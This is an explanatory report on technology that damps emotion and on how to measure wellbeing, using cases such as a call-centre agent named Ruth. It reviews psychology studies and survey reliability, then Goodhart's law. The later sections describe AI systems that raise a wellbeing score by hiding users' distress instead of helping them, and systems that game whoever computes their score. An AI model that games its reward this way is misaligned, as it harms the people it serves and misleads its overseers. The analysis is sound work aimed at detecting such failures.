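Here *pᵢ* is the share of a person's emotional experience made up of emotion *i*. Someone who feels joy, gratitude, sadness and anger equally often scores ln 4, or about 1.39, while someone who feels joy 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent scores about 0.59. In surveys of more than 37,000 people, Quoidbach and colleagues found that greater emodiversity was associated with better mental and physical health, even after they controlled for average levels of emotion.

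If the finding is right and the link is causal, removing an unpleasant emotion could do harm. A system that eliminated anger and sadness from the first person's life would lower their score from 1.39 to 0.69. But Brown and Coyne (2017) argued in *Emodiversity: Robust Predictor of Outcomes or Statistical Artifact?* that the result may come from how the researchers built and analysed the measure. Dejonckheere and colleagues tested a related measure and found that it overlapped heavily with average feeling. Once they controlled for the averages, it did not significantly improve the prediction of depressive or borderline symptoms.

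There is slightly better evidence for the value of feeling good and bad at the same time. For most people, positive feelings drop when negative ones rise, but the strength of this link varies. After Dejonckheere and colleagues controlled for averages and variability, the strength of the link was the only other measure that significantly predicted life satisfaction, though it explained at most 2 percent of the differences between people. *Mixed Emotional Experience Is Associated with and Precedes Improvements in Psychological Well-Being* examined what people in psychotherapy wrote about their treatment. The researchers coded these accounts for eight emotions and found that mixed emotions tended to come before an improvement in wellbeing.

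Tomas may therefore be better off if he can miss his wife and enjoy his grandchildren in the same afternoon. Taking away his sadness would also take away this mix of feelings. The mixed feelings came before the improvement, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Patients may become able to see both sides of their situation because they are already starting to recover.

### Hiding an emotion

In *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes* (2003), James Gross and Oliver John compared people who habitually hide their emotions with people who habitually reappraise them. They gave several groups of students a questionnaire that measures both habits, then compared the answers with reports of emotion, relationships and wellbeing.

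Students who often hid their emotions had fewer positive feelings and more negative ones, felt less authentic, were less close to other people and were less satisfied with life. The opposite was broadly true of students who often reappraised situations. These are correlations, and lonely or unhappy people may hide their emotions more because they have nobody they trust.

*The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression* (Butler, Egloff and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments, which are better evidence of cause. The researchers paired women who didn't know each other, showed them an upsetting film and asked them to discuss it. In some pairs, they privately told one woman to hide her emotions. Her partner's blood pressure rose more than that of women in pairs who behaved naturally, and the conversation went less smoothly. In a second experiment, hiding emotions also reduced rapport and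 made the women less interested in becoming friends. Reappraisal, tested in the first experiment, did not disrupt the conversation in the same way.

So hiding an emotion can affect the person who is supposed to be spared it. This may not apply to SoftVoice, however. A woman who is concentrating on keeping a straight face may respond less to what her partner says, and that could be why the conversation is stressful. A caller whose voice passes through a filter makes no such effort and responds as usual. The operator is also trying to end the call rather than form a friendship. But if software rewrote every angry message between Ruth and her manager, they might lose some of the understanding that the pairs in Butler and colleagues' study lost, though no experiment described here tests that.

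The harm also seems to come more from habitually hiding emotions than from being able to hide them. *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health* reviews research on people's ability to show more or less emotion as the situation requires. In three of the four studies that measured life satisfaction, more flexible people were more satisfied. In one of the studies, only the ability to show more emotion had a separate benefit, and only among people who were also good at hiding it. Another study found the link among European American students but not among Asian American or Latinx American students, and flexibility didn't predict later life satisfaction in any of the three groups.

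A call-centre worker who can sound cheerful to a rude customer and then complain freely to a friend is being flexible. Software that automatically softened everything she said would give her less practice at either, so a filter she can turn off for any conversation is better than a permanent one.

### Changing the interpretation

Habitual reappraisal has the best record of the ways of reducing an unpleasant emotion. The evidence covers adolescents as well as Gross and John's students. *Dealing with feelings in adolescence* found that adolescents who reappraised unpleasant or pleasant events more reported higher wellbeing. The associations were large, with standardised effect sizes of 0.97 and 1.22, where 1 means a difference of one standard deviation.

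The strategies for pleasant events included treating the event as special and giving oneself credit for it. These help people get more out of a good experience, whereas a system that damps all spikes alike would leave them with less. The study is a reason for any system that encourages reappraisal to help Ruth savour her daughter's exam result as well as put a bad call in perspective.

In these studies, people reinterpreted their own experiences, usually knowing the facts. Ruth, for example, might reasonably tell herself that one rude customer doesn't reflect on her work. The evidence gives much less support to a system that supplies the interpretation. None of the studies compared true reappraisals with false ones, so a designer can't cite them to justify comforting lies like the story about the payroll software.

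### Dulling the feeling

Antidepressants provide the closest real-world case of long-term emotional dulling. Many patients say the drugs leave them feeling flat, unable to cry at a funeral or get excited about good news. *Emotional Blunting with Antidepressant Treatments* (Goodwin, Price and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, and about 46 percent reported emotional blunting.

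But depression itself can take away pleasure and interest. In the survey, people with worse depression also reported more blunting, with a correlation of about 0.52. Some may have been describing symptoms of depression that the drug hadn't fully treated. The survey had no comparable group of unmedicated people with depression, so it can't show how much of the blunting the drugs caused.

Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by giving the drug to people who weren't depressed. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 66 volunteers took either escitalopram, a common antidepressant, or a placebo for at least three weeks, without knowing which. In one of the tests that followed, they had to use feedback to work out which of two options was usually right, and adjust when the answer changed. Volunteers on escitalopram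 responded less to the feedback, but their attention and memory were largely unaffected.

The volunteers were healthy, so depression can't explain that result. The finding suggests that the drug weakens people's response to reward, which could be part of what patients call blunting. But although the trial isolated the drug's effect, it measured only learning, and someone who responds less to points in a computer task might still be delighted by a grandchild. The survey measured the emotional experience itself but couldn't isolate its cause. Together, the two studies make it likely that the drugs blunt some people's emotions, but they don't show how many people are affected.

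Some people who feel emotionally blunted don't object to it. Someone coming out of severe depression may find it a relief to feel less of everything, at least for a while. This makes it harder to decide whether the capacity to be moved meets Reichlin's condition that people deeply miss a good when they lose it. Some patients clearly do miss it, but others may be glad to lose the despair and notice only later that they have lost joy too.

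The comparison with a damping system is loose, because a drug acts all day for weeks or months. Still, the designers of a system that intervenes at every spike would need to check whether users are losing pleasant feelings as well as unpleasant ones.

### Wanting to feel bad

People sometimes want to feel angry or sad. In *The Secret to Happiness*, Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) asked 2,324 university students in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Students whose actual emotions were closer to the ones they wanted tended to report higher life satisfaction and fewer depressive symptoms, even when the emotions they wanted were unpleasant.

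Most students wanted to feel pleasant emotions more than they did. But about one in ten wanted to feel more anger, hatred or other unpleasant emotions, and about one in nine wanted to feel less love, empathy or similar emotions. Tamir gives the example of someone who reads about child abuse, feels little anger, and thinks she should feel more.

For a person like that, a system that reduced anger would widen the gap between the emotion she has and the emotion she wants. The study doesn't prove that closing the gap makes people happier, since students who are generally content may also be content with their emotions. The students were also asked about emotions in general, so we can't infer from their answers whether Ruth wants to be furious at a particular moment. But the study does undermine the assumption that people would always want a system to remove an unpleasant feeling.

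### When reducing spikes clearly helps

A panic attack is a sudden surge of intense fear, often with a racing heart and a feeling that one is about to die. People with panic disorder have repeated attacks and may stop going to places where they fear another one. There is usually no danger, so the fear is unwarranted and gives the person no useful information. Bighelli, Castellazzi and colleagues (2018), in *Antidepressants versus Placebo for Panic Disorder in Adults*, reviewed 41 randomised trials and concluded that antidepressants work better than placebo in the short term, although more people stop taking them because of side effects. The antidepressants reviewed include the class that Langley and colleagues tested, so a type of drug that can dull a healthy person's response to reward can also relieve panic in people with the disorder.

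Cognitive behavioural therapy, the main psychological treatment, also aims to reduce panic, but therapists often ask patients to bring on the feared sensations deliberately, for example by breathing fast or spinning in a chair. This teaches patients that a pounding heart isn't dangerous. A system that calmed someone at the first sign of a racing heart would reduce their fear that day, but it could interfere with this learning and perhaps keep the disorder going. A designer working on panic should therefore measure attacks and avoidance over months, and accept some extra spikes in the first weeks.

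Severe mood instability is another strong case. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of extreme energy or elation in which they may spend all their savings or put themselves in danger. These episodes usually last days to months, too long to be spikes in the strict sense, but treatment does aim to make extreme moods rarer. *Long-Term Lithium Therapy for Bipolar Disorder* (Geddes, Burgess and colleagues, 2004) combined five randomised trials with 770 patients. Over one to two years, about 60 percent of patients on placebo relapsed, compared with 40 percent on lithium, so the drug prevented a relapse in about one in five patients.

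Bipolar disorder is an exception to the rule that a system should leave good days alone, because an extreme high can do as much damage as an extreme low. But patients don't necessarily have unusual swings in everyday pleasure. *Bidirectional associations among positive affect, anhedonia and meaning in life* found no significant difference in the variability of positive feelings between healthy people and people in a depressive episode, with or without bipolar disorder. The study was small and may have missed a real difference. Still, a clinic can't safely use the size of people's daily ups and downs to decide who needs a mood stabiliser.

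Researchers tested these treatments by counting relapses or panic symptoms in people with a diagnosed disorder. They didn't treat a flatter emotional record as a success in itself, which is how these treatments differ from a general-purpose damping system. The table compares this evidence with the evidence for the other kinds of damping.

| Kind of damping | Best evidence | Direction of effect | Confidence |
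|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cause of distress | Indirect: average feeling is the best predictor of life satisfaction in the data of Dejonckheere and colleagues | Probably good | Moderate |
| Steadying the feelings of healthy people | Dejonckheere and colleagues, correlational | Little or no benefit beyond a better average | Moderate; nobody here tested imposed steadiness |
| Reappraising one's own unpleasant experiences | Gross and John; *Dealing with feelings in adolescence* | Good | Moderate; low if a system supplies the interpretation |
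| Hiding one's own emotions | Gross and John; experiments by Butler and colleagues | Bad as a habit, and stressful for conversation partners | Moderate |
| Hiding emotions with software | No direct test | Unknown | Very low |
| Dulling a single episode, as with a breathing exercise | No direct test of lasting effects | Unknown | Very low |
| Dulling emotion for weeks or months | Goodwin and colleagues; trial by Langley and colleagues | Blunts some people's emotions, pleasant ones included | Moderate that it happens; low on how often |
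| Reducing an emotion the person wants to feel | Tamir and colleagues, correlational | Probably bad | Low |
| Treating panic disorder | Trials reviewed by Bighelli and colleagues | Good in the short term | High |
| Preventing episodes of bipolar disorder | Trials combined by Geddes and colleagues | Good | High |

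## How to choose a measure of wellbeing

Nearly all the evidence on damping comes from asking people how they feel. A company that runs a damping system also has voice recordings and usage logs, which are cheaper to collect and available immediately, but are much weaker evidence of how people's lives are going.

*Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), advises national statistics offices on how to ask people about their wellbeing. It covers people's evaluations of their lives, their affect, and their sense of living well, which it calls eudaimonia. It rules out proxy answers, such as a husband answering for his wife. A model's estimate of a user's stress from their transcripts is much like a proxy answer.

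### How much of a score is noise

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Researchers usually check this by asking the same people twice and correlating their answers. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large, the correlation estimates

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 0.6 means that about 60 percent of the variance in people's scores is real and the rest is noise. In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2007) asked 229 employed women in Texas about their lives and the previous day, then repeated the questions two weeks later.

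| What the women reported | Correlation over two weeks |
|---|---|
| Household income | 0.96 |
| Satisfaction with life at home | 0.74 |
| Satisfaction with work | 0.68 |
| Positive feelings during the day | 0.68 |
| Net affect (positive feelings minus negative ones) | 0.64 |
| Negative feelings during the day | 0.60 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.59 |
| Anger or hostility during the day | 0.54 |
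| Share of the day when the strongest feeling was negative | 0.50 |

Some of the instability in the daily feelings is real, because one Wednesday differs from another.

A reliability of around 0.6 is adequate for measuring groups but poor for measuring individuals. Suppose scores on a 0–10 question have a standard deviation of 2 across a call centre and a reliability of 0.6. The error in one answer has a standard deviation of about 1.3 (2 × √0.4), and the error in the difference between two answers about 1.8. If Ruth drops from 7 to 5, that could easily be noise, and a system that adjusted itself to each agent's latest answer would often be responding to measurement error. But the average change among 200 agents has a standard error of about 0.13, so a drop of half a point across the group would be hard to dismiss as noise.

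### Asking about moments

Experience sampling, the method used in the studies of emotional variability, prompts people by phone to report how they feel and often what they are doing. It relies very little on memory, so it comes closest to the moment-by-moment record that a hedonist wants to add up. Krueger and Schkade cite one study that found a correlation of 0.65 between experienced happiness on a weekend day and on a weekday.

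Experience sampling is demanding, though. In its annex on evidence, the OECD (2025) describes a Canadian pilot in which an app interrupted people up to five times a day for thirty days, or up to 150 times in total, to ask how happy, anxious, relaxed, focused or in control of their emotions they felt. The privacy risk is also high because the answers show where people were, who was with them and how they felt. Ruth's employer could use her answers to work out that her mood sinks whenever her manager visits.

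The day reconstruction method uses one long session instead of repeated interruptions. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or a commute, and rate their feelings in each. Women in a Texas study took 45 to 75 minutes and received $150 for two sessions, so the method is impractical for a company to use daily. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* tests a shorter version in seven countries.

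Whether a diary written the next day can replace prompts depends on what the designer wants to know. *A Comparison of Affect Ratings Obtained with Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2010) concludes that this diary method, called day reconstruction, gives reasonably reliable estimates of the strength of people's feelings and how they vary over the day. But *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* (Lucas, Wallsworth and colleagues, 2020) used both methods for the same moments and found that how well they agreed varied considerably depending on the analysis, so the diary may not show single spikes.

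Asking about a longer period is easier but riskier. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reviews research indicating that people recall recent feelings from actual events, but fill in distant ones from beliefs about how they usually feel. After a month of treatment, Tomas might describe his last few weeks based on how he usually felt before it.

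The OECD recommends asking about feelings over 24 hours or less. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives a short set of questions about how happy, worried, calm and sad people felt yesterday, each answered from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). Yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, so the OECD wants at least 2,000 respondents and ideally 5,000. A call centre with 200 agents would have to ask each of them on many different days, which averages out the unusual days but isn't as good as asking more people.

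### Asking about life as a whole

The OECD's main wellbeing question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. It fits the view that wellbeing is a person's own judgment of their life, and about nine in ten OECD countries already ask it in official surveys. Answering takes a few seconds, and the OECD recommends asking at least once a year. The question is less intrusive than a diary, although an agent may still not want an employer to see a low score.

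Krueger and Schkade's 0.59 is typical for a single question. Lucas reports a correlation of 0.62 between answers given at the start and end of an hour-long interview. Surveys that follow people for years can separate slow changes in people's lives from measurement error, and their estimates are a little higher, at 0.67 to 0.75.

Asking several similar questions makes a measure more reliable because the errors partly cancel. For the five-question Satisfaction with Life Scale, three studies found correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 between scores taken two weeks to two months apart. Two others found lower correlations, 0.64 over two months and 0.50 over ten weeks.

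A reliable answer could still be wrong, so researchers also check whether life satisfaction scores correlate with other things they should. Lucas notes that low scores predict suicidal behaviour. He also cites an average correlation of 0.42 between people's own reports of their wellbeing and reports by people who know them. The two agree to some extent, but many people could still be unhappier than their friends think.

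### Flourishing scales

A flourishing scale measures several parts of a good life. The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA model, for example, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The OECD has a shorter set of questions about whether people find what they do worthwhile, and their autonomy, competence, self-esteem and personal growth. The OECD is preparing separate guidance on relationships.

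These scales come closest to an objective-list account, but they record how people feel about the goods on the list. Ruth may give her relationships a 9 even if her best friend secretly despises her, and a list theorist would say that her score is too high.

A standard formula shows how much extra questions can help. If each of *n* questions has reliability *r* and they all measure the same thing, their average has a reliability of

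nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five questions, each with a reliability of 0.6, would together reach 0.88. But PERMA's five parts are meant to differ, so this calculation applies to several questions about one part, such as relationships, not to the whole scale. An overall score can also hide a loss in one part when another part improves. If damping raises Ruth's positive emotion score from 4 to 8 and lowers her relationships score from 8 to 4, her total is unchanged, so a designer should report each part separately.

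A long questionnaire is better given every few months than every day. It asks about self-worth and close relationships, which is a good reason for someone other than the employer to hold the answers.

### Use, retention and ratings

Companies often judge a product by how long people use it, whether they come back and how they rate it. These measures fit the idea that people's choices reveal what they want. Usage logs are continuous and cost almost nothing to collect, but they can record hours very accurately while providing little information about wellbeing. They also reduce users' privacy, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to ask users anything.

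*Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) argues that behaviour can't reliably measure wellbeing, because research relating it to people's own reports is limited and inconclusive. The paper also acknowledges why companies use behaviour, since people would soon tire of answering wellbeing questions every time they opened an app. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) describes a viewer who realises at 3 a.m. that they have spent another evening binge-watching, and regrets it. If viewing time were the measure, those hours would count as a success.

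Ratings are a little better because users at least give an opinion. But the company can learn from Ruth's five-star rating of a calming video only that she liked it, not whether anyone refunded her pay.

Some behaviour outside the product is more informative. The OECD notes that people dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and that unhappy marriages are more likely to end in divorce. An employer should therefore worry if resignations rise while agents' stress scores fall. But this warning may come too late to help the agents who left, and others may be miserable but unable to afford to leave.

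### Faces, voices, text and bodies

Software can estimate people's emotions from their facial movements, the pitch of their voice, the words in their emails or their heart rate, all day and without asking them. This is especially invasive because people can't easily stop their faces from moving, and a microphone may pick up colleagues who never agreed to take part. The estimates are at best a proxy for affect, so they fit hedonism better than any other account of wellbeing.

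Outward expression is a weak guide to feeling. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But expressions vary greatly across cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none.

Scowling can be a poor measure of anger even when software detects every scowl. Suppose an agent is angry for 100 minutes out of 1,000, and scowls for 30 percent of the angry minutes and 5 percent of the others, perhaps from concentration. It then scowls for 30 minutes while angry and 45 minutes while not angry. Software that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong for 60 percent of the minutes it labeled, and would miss 70 of the 100 angry minutes.

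Better software could reduce these errors by using more evidence. A language model that reads Ruth's complaint about her payslip has good reason to think she is angry, whatever her expression. But its judgment still depends on what she chooses to write. Developers also often train emotion recognition software on labels from human observers. A high score on such data shows that the software agrees with the observers, who may be mistaken about what the person felt.

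SoftVoice makes callers sound calmer without calming them. A wellbeing score based on voice could likewise improve without people feeling any better. The OECD considered biometric and social media data when it planned to revise its guidelines, but the new guidelines don't take them up.

### When the same feeling gets a different number

Two people who feel equally good could rate their wellbeing as 6 and 8, because people use scales differently. The OECD recommends a 0–10 scale with words only at the two ends, since people interpret phrases such as "somewhat satisfied" in different ways. Economists have disputed whether different people's answers are comparable at all. The OECD sides with researchers who think they are, largely because the answers relate to outcomes such as health.

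Comparing Tomas with his earlier self removes any fixed difference between how he and other people use the scale, but it doesn't help if his own use of the scale changes. Suppose he rates his life 5 before treatment and 6 a year later, but when he looks back, he says the earlier year was a 7. His two ratings show a gain of one point, while his own comparison shows a loss of one. Either he has misremembered or a 6 no longer means what it did. The OECD's question about satisfaction one year ago would reveal this discrepancy but not its cause.

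The OECD also tells researchers to look for people who give the same answer to every question, especially at the very top or bottom of the scale, because they may be bored or confused. But someone with severe emotional blunting might truthfully answer 0 for happy, worried, joyful, angry and sad. Deleting those answers would exclude the people whom the treatment had affected most, so it would be better to contact them.

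Mood and setting also shift answers. Krueger and Schkade mention research in which the weather, the order of the questions and even finding a dime influenced reported life satisfaction. One study they cite attributes 4 to 25 percent of the variance in various affect and satisfaction measures to the situation, and a second study attributes 12 to 34 percent to it. But Lucas reports that an hour of other survey questions had no major effect on life satisfaction ratings, which suggests that much of the instability is random.

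Averaging over many people reduces random errors, but not errors that all go in the same direction. The OECD notes that people report higher wellbeing by phone than in person, and often lower wellbeing online. A company that moved from phone to web surveys halfway through a trial might see a decline that had nothing to do with its system. The OECD also advises against asking about wellbeing straight after questions that stir strong emotions, so a company shouldn't ask Ruth how her life is going just after showing her pictures of her children.

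### What a damped person's scores would look like

Suppose one system halves all of Ruth's feelings, pleasant and unpleasant. The table shows a working day as she might reconstruct it, with happiness and anger rated from 0 to 10.

| Part of the day | Hours | Happy | Angry | Happy minus angry | After damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calls | 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 | −2 |
| Paperwork | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
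| Evening with her daughter | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Ruth's average difference falls from 2 to 1 over the whole day, but rises from −1 to −0.5 over her eight hours at work. An employer who surveyed her only during her shift would see the improvement, miss the evening with her daughter, and conclude that the system was helping her.

The share of the day when her strongest feeling is negative, which researchers call the U-index, doesn't change. Anger outweighs happiness only during the calls, so the share is one third with or without damping. The U-index works even if people use the scale differently, as long as each person uses it consistently across feelings, but it can't detect damping that shrinks all feelings in proportion.

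The OECD's four short questions could even show a large improvement. Suppose Ruth starts at 6 for happy, 4 for calm, 4 for worried and 4 for sad. Her positive average is 5 and her negative average is 4, so her balance is 1. If damping takes her to 3 for happy, 8 for calm, and 2 for both worried and sad, her balance rises to 3.5 even though her happiness score has halved. Some of this gain may be real, because calm is pleasant. But the designer would notice the lost happiness only by looking at the four answers separately.

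Suppose a different system leaves Ruth's feelings alone but filters her voice and emails so that nobody can tell when she is angry. Her own answers stay the same at first, though they may get worse later if the causes of her anger go unnoticed.

| Measure | Ruth's feelings are dulled | Ruth's feelings are only hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Her reports of anger and sadness | Improvement | No change at first |
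| Her reports of happiness | Loss | No change at first |
| Net affect, whole day | Loss if the day was good on balance, otherwise improvement | No change at first |
| U-index | No change | No change at first |
| Balance of the OECD's four feelings | Possible improvement | No change at first |
| Life satisfaction | Could go either way | No change at first |
| Flourishing questions, taken separately | Possible loss, for example in engagement or relationships | Possible loss in relationships later |
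| Hours of use and retention | Improvement if she comes to rely on the system | Improvement if she keeps the filter on |
| Face | Probable improvement | No change |
| Filtered voice and emails | Probable improvement | Improvement |
| How much good news lifts her | Loss | No change |

Ruth's life satisfaction could rise or fall, because she might be relieved to feel less anger or might find her life flat. The measures based on her filtered voice and emails are the only ones in the table that would immediately and reliably record hiding her feelings as an improvement, even though the feelings haven't changed.

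The last row is meant to measure a capacity. If Ruth reports little joy this month, she may have become less able to feel it, or she may just have had a dull month. One way to tell is to compare how she feels after good news with how she usually feels. If her feelings were halved, news like her daughter's exam result would lift her only half as much. Researchers would need several such events per person, because a single pair of ratings is noisy. The OECD's questions about autonomy and competence also concern capacities, but none covers whether people can still respond emotionally to events.

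### A procedure for choosing

Before collecting any data, the designer should write down which account of wellbeing the system is meant to serve and what would count as a loss. A designer who wants Ruth to feel better needs data on her evenings as well as her shifts. If the designer instead thinks she is better off when she gets what she wants, the data must show whether she got her money.

At least one measure should be something the system can't change directly. A voice score, for example, can't be used to judge a system that alters voices. Training a system to raise any measure creates further problems. An independent researcher could ask Ruth how satisfied she is with her life, without sharing her individual answers with the system or her employer. But a system that alters her mood may also alter those answers, so the designer should also check a fact that doesn't depend on mood, such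 as whether payroll has refunded her.

Researchers should also measure wellbeing after a delay. Van der Maden and colleagues note that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems are optimised quickly, so a week of good scores may be a poor guide to wellbeing over the year. For a three-month trial, researchers could survey participants before it starts, at the end, and again a month after switching the system off. They should use the same questions and survey method each time, and compare the same days of the week. A group without the system would help them separate its effects from those of the season.

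The set should also include a measure of capacities, such as how much good news lifts people or whether they can still be angry on a friend's behalf. This is the hardest part because established surveys contain few suitable questions. The designer should test new questions on people the system hasn't affected, to check that their answers are reasonably stable.

For a call centre with 200 agents, a workable set of measures might be the life satisfaction question and separate ratings of happiness, worry, calm and sadness on several days before, during and after the trial. Thirty volunteers could also keep a short diary of good and bad events. The company could count how many pay disputes and justified customer complaints it had resolved, which needs no new data about anyone's feelings. The designer might still use a voice score to decide when to offer a break, but shouldn't use it to judge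 whether the breaks helped the agents.

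## What goes wrong when a system is trained to raise the measure

A company can spoil a good measure of wellbeing by rewarding a system for raising it. Contented people tend to speak calmly, so Ruth's tone of voice is some evidence of how her life is going, but it is much weaker evidence once software is rewarded for changing it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

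*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A designer would look for a different sign of each.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a company tries out many calming scripts on its call-centre agents and keeps the one with the best wellbeing score. A script can score well because it helps, or because the agents who tried it happened to have a good week. The winning script probably benefited from luck, so it will do less good than its score suggests, an effect called regressional Goodhart.

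The size of the shortfall depends on how noisy the score is. Write a script's score as

M = W + E

where *W* is the true benefit to wellbeing and *E* is an independent error, both measured from their averages. Suppose *W* and *E* are normally distributed with equal variance. If we know only that they add up to *m*, we have no reason to expect one to be larger than the other, so each is *m*/2 on average. A script that scores 6 points above average therefore adds only about 3 points of wellbeing. If the score had a reliability of 0.6, the true benefit would be about 3.6 points.

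Testing more scripts widens the gap. If *W* and *E* each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 scripts will score about 2.2 points above average, and the best of 100 about 3.5. Their true benefits will be about 1.1 and 1.8 points. So the longer search is still worthwhile, but the company will overstate its success by more.

Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can escape this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a designer can estimate how much luck to expect and lower the score accordingly. The company can detect it by testing the winning script again on different agents. In the example, the score would fall by about half. But a retest exposes only luck, so a script that scores well because it teaches agents to give cheerful answers will score well again.

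Rare but enormous errors do more damage. Suppose a software bug adds 20 points to the score of one of the hundred scripts. That script will almost certainly score highest whatever it does for the agents, and on average its true benefit will be zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how likely such extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a measure too far is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful.

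### Leaving the familiar range

A relationship that holds among ordinary cases may not hold at the extremes. Suppose an agent's wellbeing *W* depends on how calm the agent feels, *c*, on a scale from 0 to 10:

W = 2c − 0.15c²

The company surveys agents whose calmness lies between 2 and 5. Their wellbeing rises from 3.4 to 6.25, or about 0.95 for each point of calmness, and a straight line fits the data well. Extended to a calmness of 10, the line predicts a wellbeing of 11, but the formula gives 5, which is lower than the 5.6 of an agent with a calmness of 4. If the company trains a system to make all agents as calm as possible, the system will push them well past about 6.7, the calmness at which wellbeing is highest.

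Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. In the example, the curve was already there but was too slight to notice among the agents surveyed. The relationship can also change altogether. They mention wind gauges that read too low in winds faster than the gauges were built for. Similarly, a quiet, even voice may usually mean that an agent is calm, but in a terrible month it may mean that the agent is exhausted. A system that rewards that voice could then be rewarding exhaustion.

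*Embedded Agency* considers this harder to anticipate than bad luck in a selection, because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it optimises harder. We can therefore learn little about near-total calm from a successful trial of mild calming. The problem would show up as a weaker or reversed link between the score and wellbeing among people with the best scores. Companies tend to follow up with the agents who score worst, but to detect this problem they should also talk to the ones who look perfectly calm.

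### Changing the score without the feeling

A system can also interfere with the link between wellbeing and the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Ruth's wellbeing affects her tone of voice, and the software computes a stress score from her tone. Coaching her to speak evenly changes her tone and therefore the score, but the change in tone doesn't affect her wellbeing. Filtering the audio before the software analyses it can change the score without any coaching.

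A system can also act on something that affects both wellbeing and the score, such as the number of calls in a shift. This may improve wellbeing. But once every agent has a light workload, workload no longer explains why some agents sound more stressed than others. The remaining differences may be mostly incidental differences in voice and mood, so the company can't rely on the score as much when it decides what to do next.

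*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, gives an example. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so the learned score may come to increase with length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Suppose a damping system has ten units of effort to use on Ruth. Each unit of real help, such as chasing her missing pay, raises both her wellbeing and the measure by 1. Each unit used to hide her distress raises the measure by 2 but lowers her wellbeing by 0.5.

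| Units of help | Units of hiding | Change in the measure | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 5 | 5 | +15 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | +17 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | +20 | −5 |

Each unit that moves from help to hiding raises the measure by 1 and lowers Ruth's wellbeing by 1.5. A system that maximises the measure puts all ten units into hiding, so the measure rises by 20 while her wellbeing falls by 5. This happens even if the system has no preference for deceiving people. If each unit of hiding added only 0.9 to the measure, the same system would put all ten into help.

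Early results could be much better for the user than later ones. Suppose the first unit of help gets Ruth her refund and adds 4 to both the measure and her wellbeing, the second fixes her rota and adds 3 to both, and any further help adds 1 as before. The system will now help her twice, because nothing else raises the measure as much, and her wellbeing will rise by 7. It will then use the remaining eight units for hiding, which takes the measure from 7 to 23 and her wellbeing from 7 down to 3. A company that ended its trial after two units would not see this fall in her wellbeing.

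The sign of this failure is that the score keeps improving after the number of resolved complaints levels off. Ruth's answers to an independent survey also won't match her score if only her voice has changed.

A measure can become less informative before anyone is worse off. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated web documents competing to be ranked highly by a language model. In each round, they identified the features of the top-ranked documents and had a second model rewrite some of the others to match. A third model judged quality.

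After 20 rounds, resemblance to the winners correlated less with quality in all six subject areas. For general web questions, the correlation fell from 0.202 to 0.095. When the researchers replaced the winners' features with random targets in three of the areas, the correlation fell much less or not at all. Yet average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in one. The study looked at documents rather than moods, and the correlations were weak from the start, but a company could run an equivalent check every few months by recalculating how well its stress score predicts agents' own reports.

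### People and systems that game the score

Measures also fail when somebody else has a reason to manipulate them, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. If an employer pays team leaders a bonus for each point that their agents' burnout scores fall during a month, a team leader could earn it by giving everyone a dreadful first week and an easy last one.

People call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

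Agents can game the score too. If the software offers a break whenever an agent sounds stressed, a tired agent may learn to speak sharply to get a minute's rest. This makes the score less accurate, but it may well be good for the agent's wellbeing.

Scores that cluster just past a threshold, or change suddenly around bonus dates, are signs that people are gaming the measure. An employer can also compare a measure that team leaders know about with one they don't.

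The system itself could game the score if it worked out how to influence whoever or whatever computes it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its experiments were unlikely to capture this, because the models it studied were too weak to adopt such strategies. It also warns that its findings might not hold for stronger models, so they shouldn't reassure anyone about the systems companies use now.

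### Objectives that leave something out

Some parts of wellbeing are hard to measure, so a designer may leave them out of the measure and hope that they don't decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain assumptions this hope always fails eventually.

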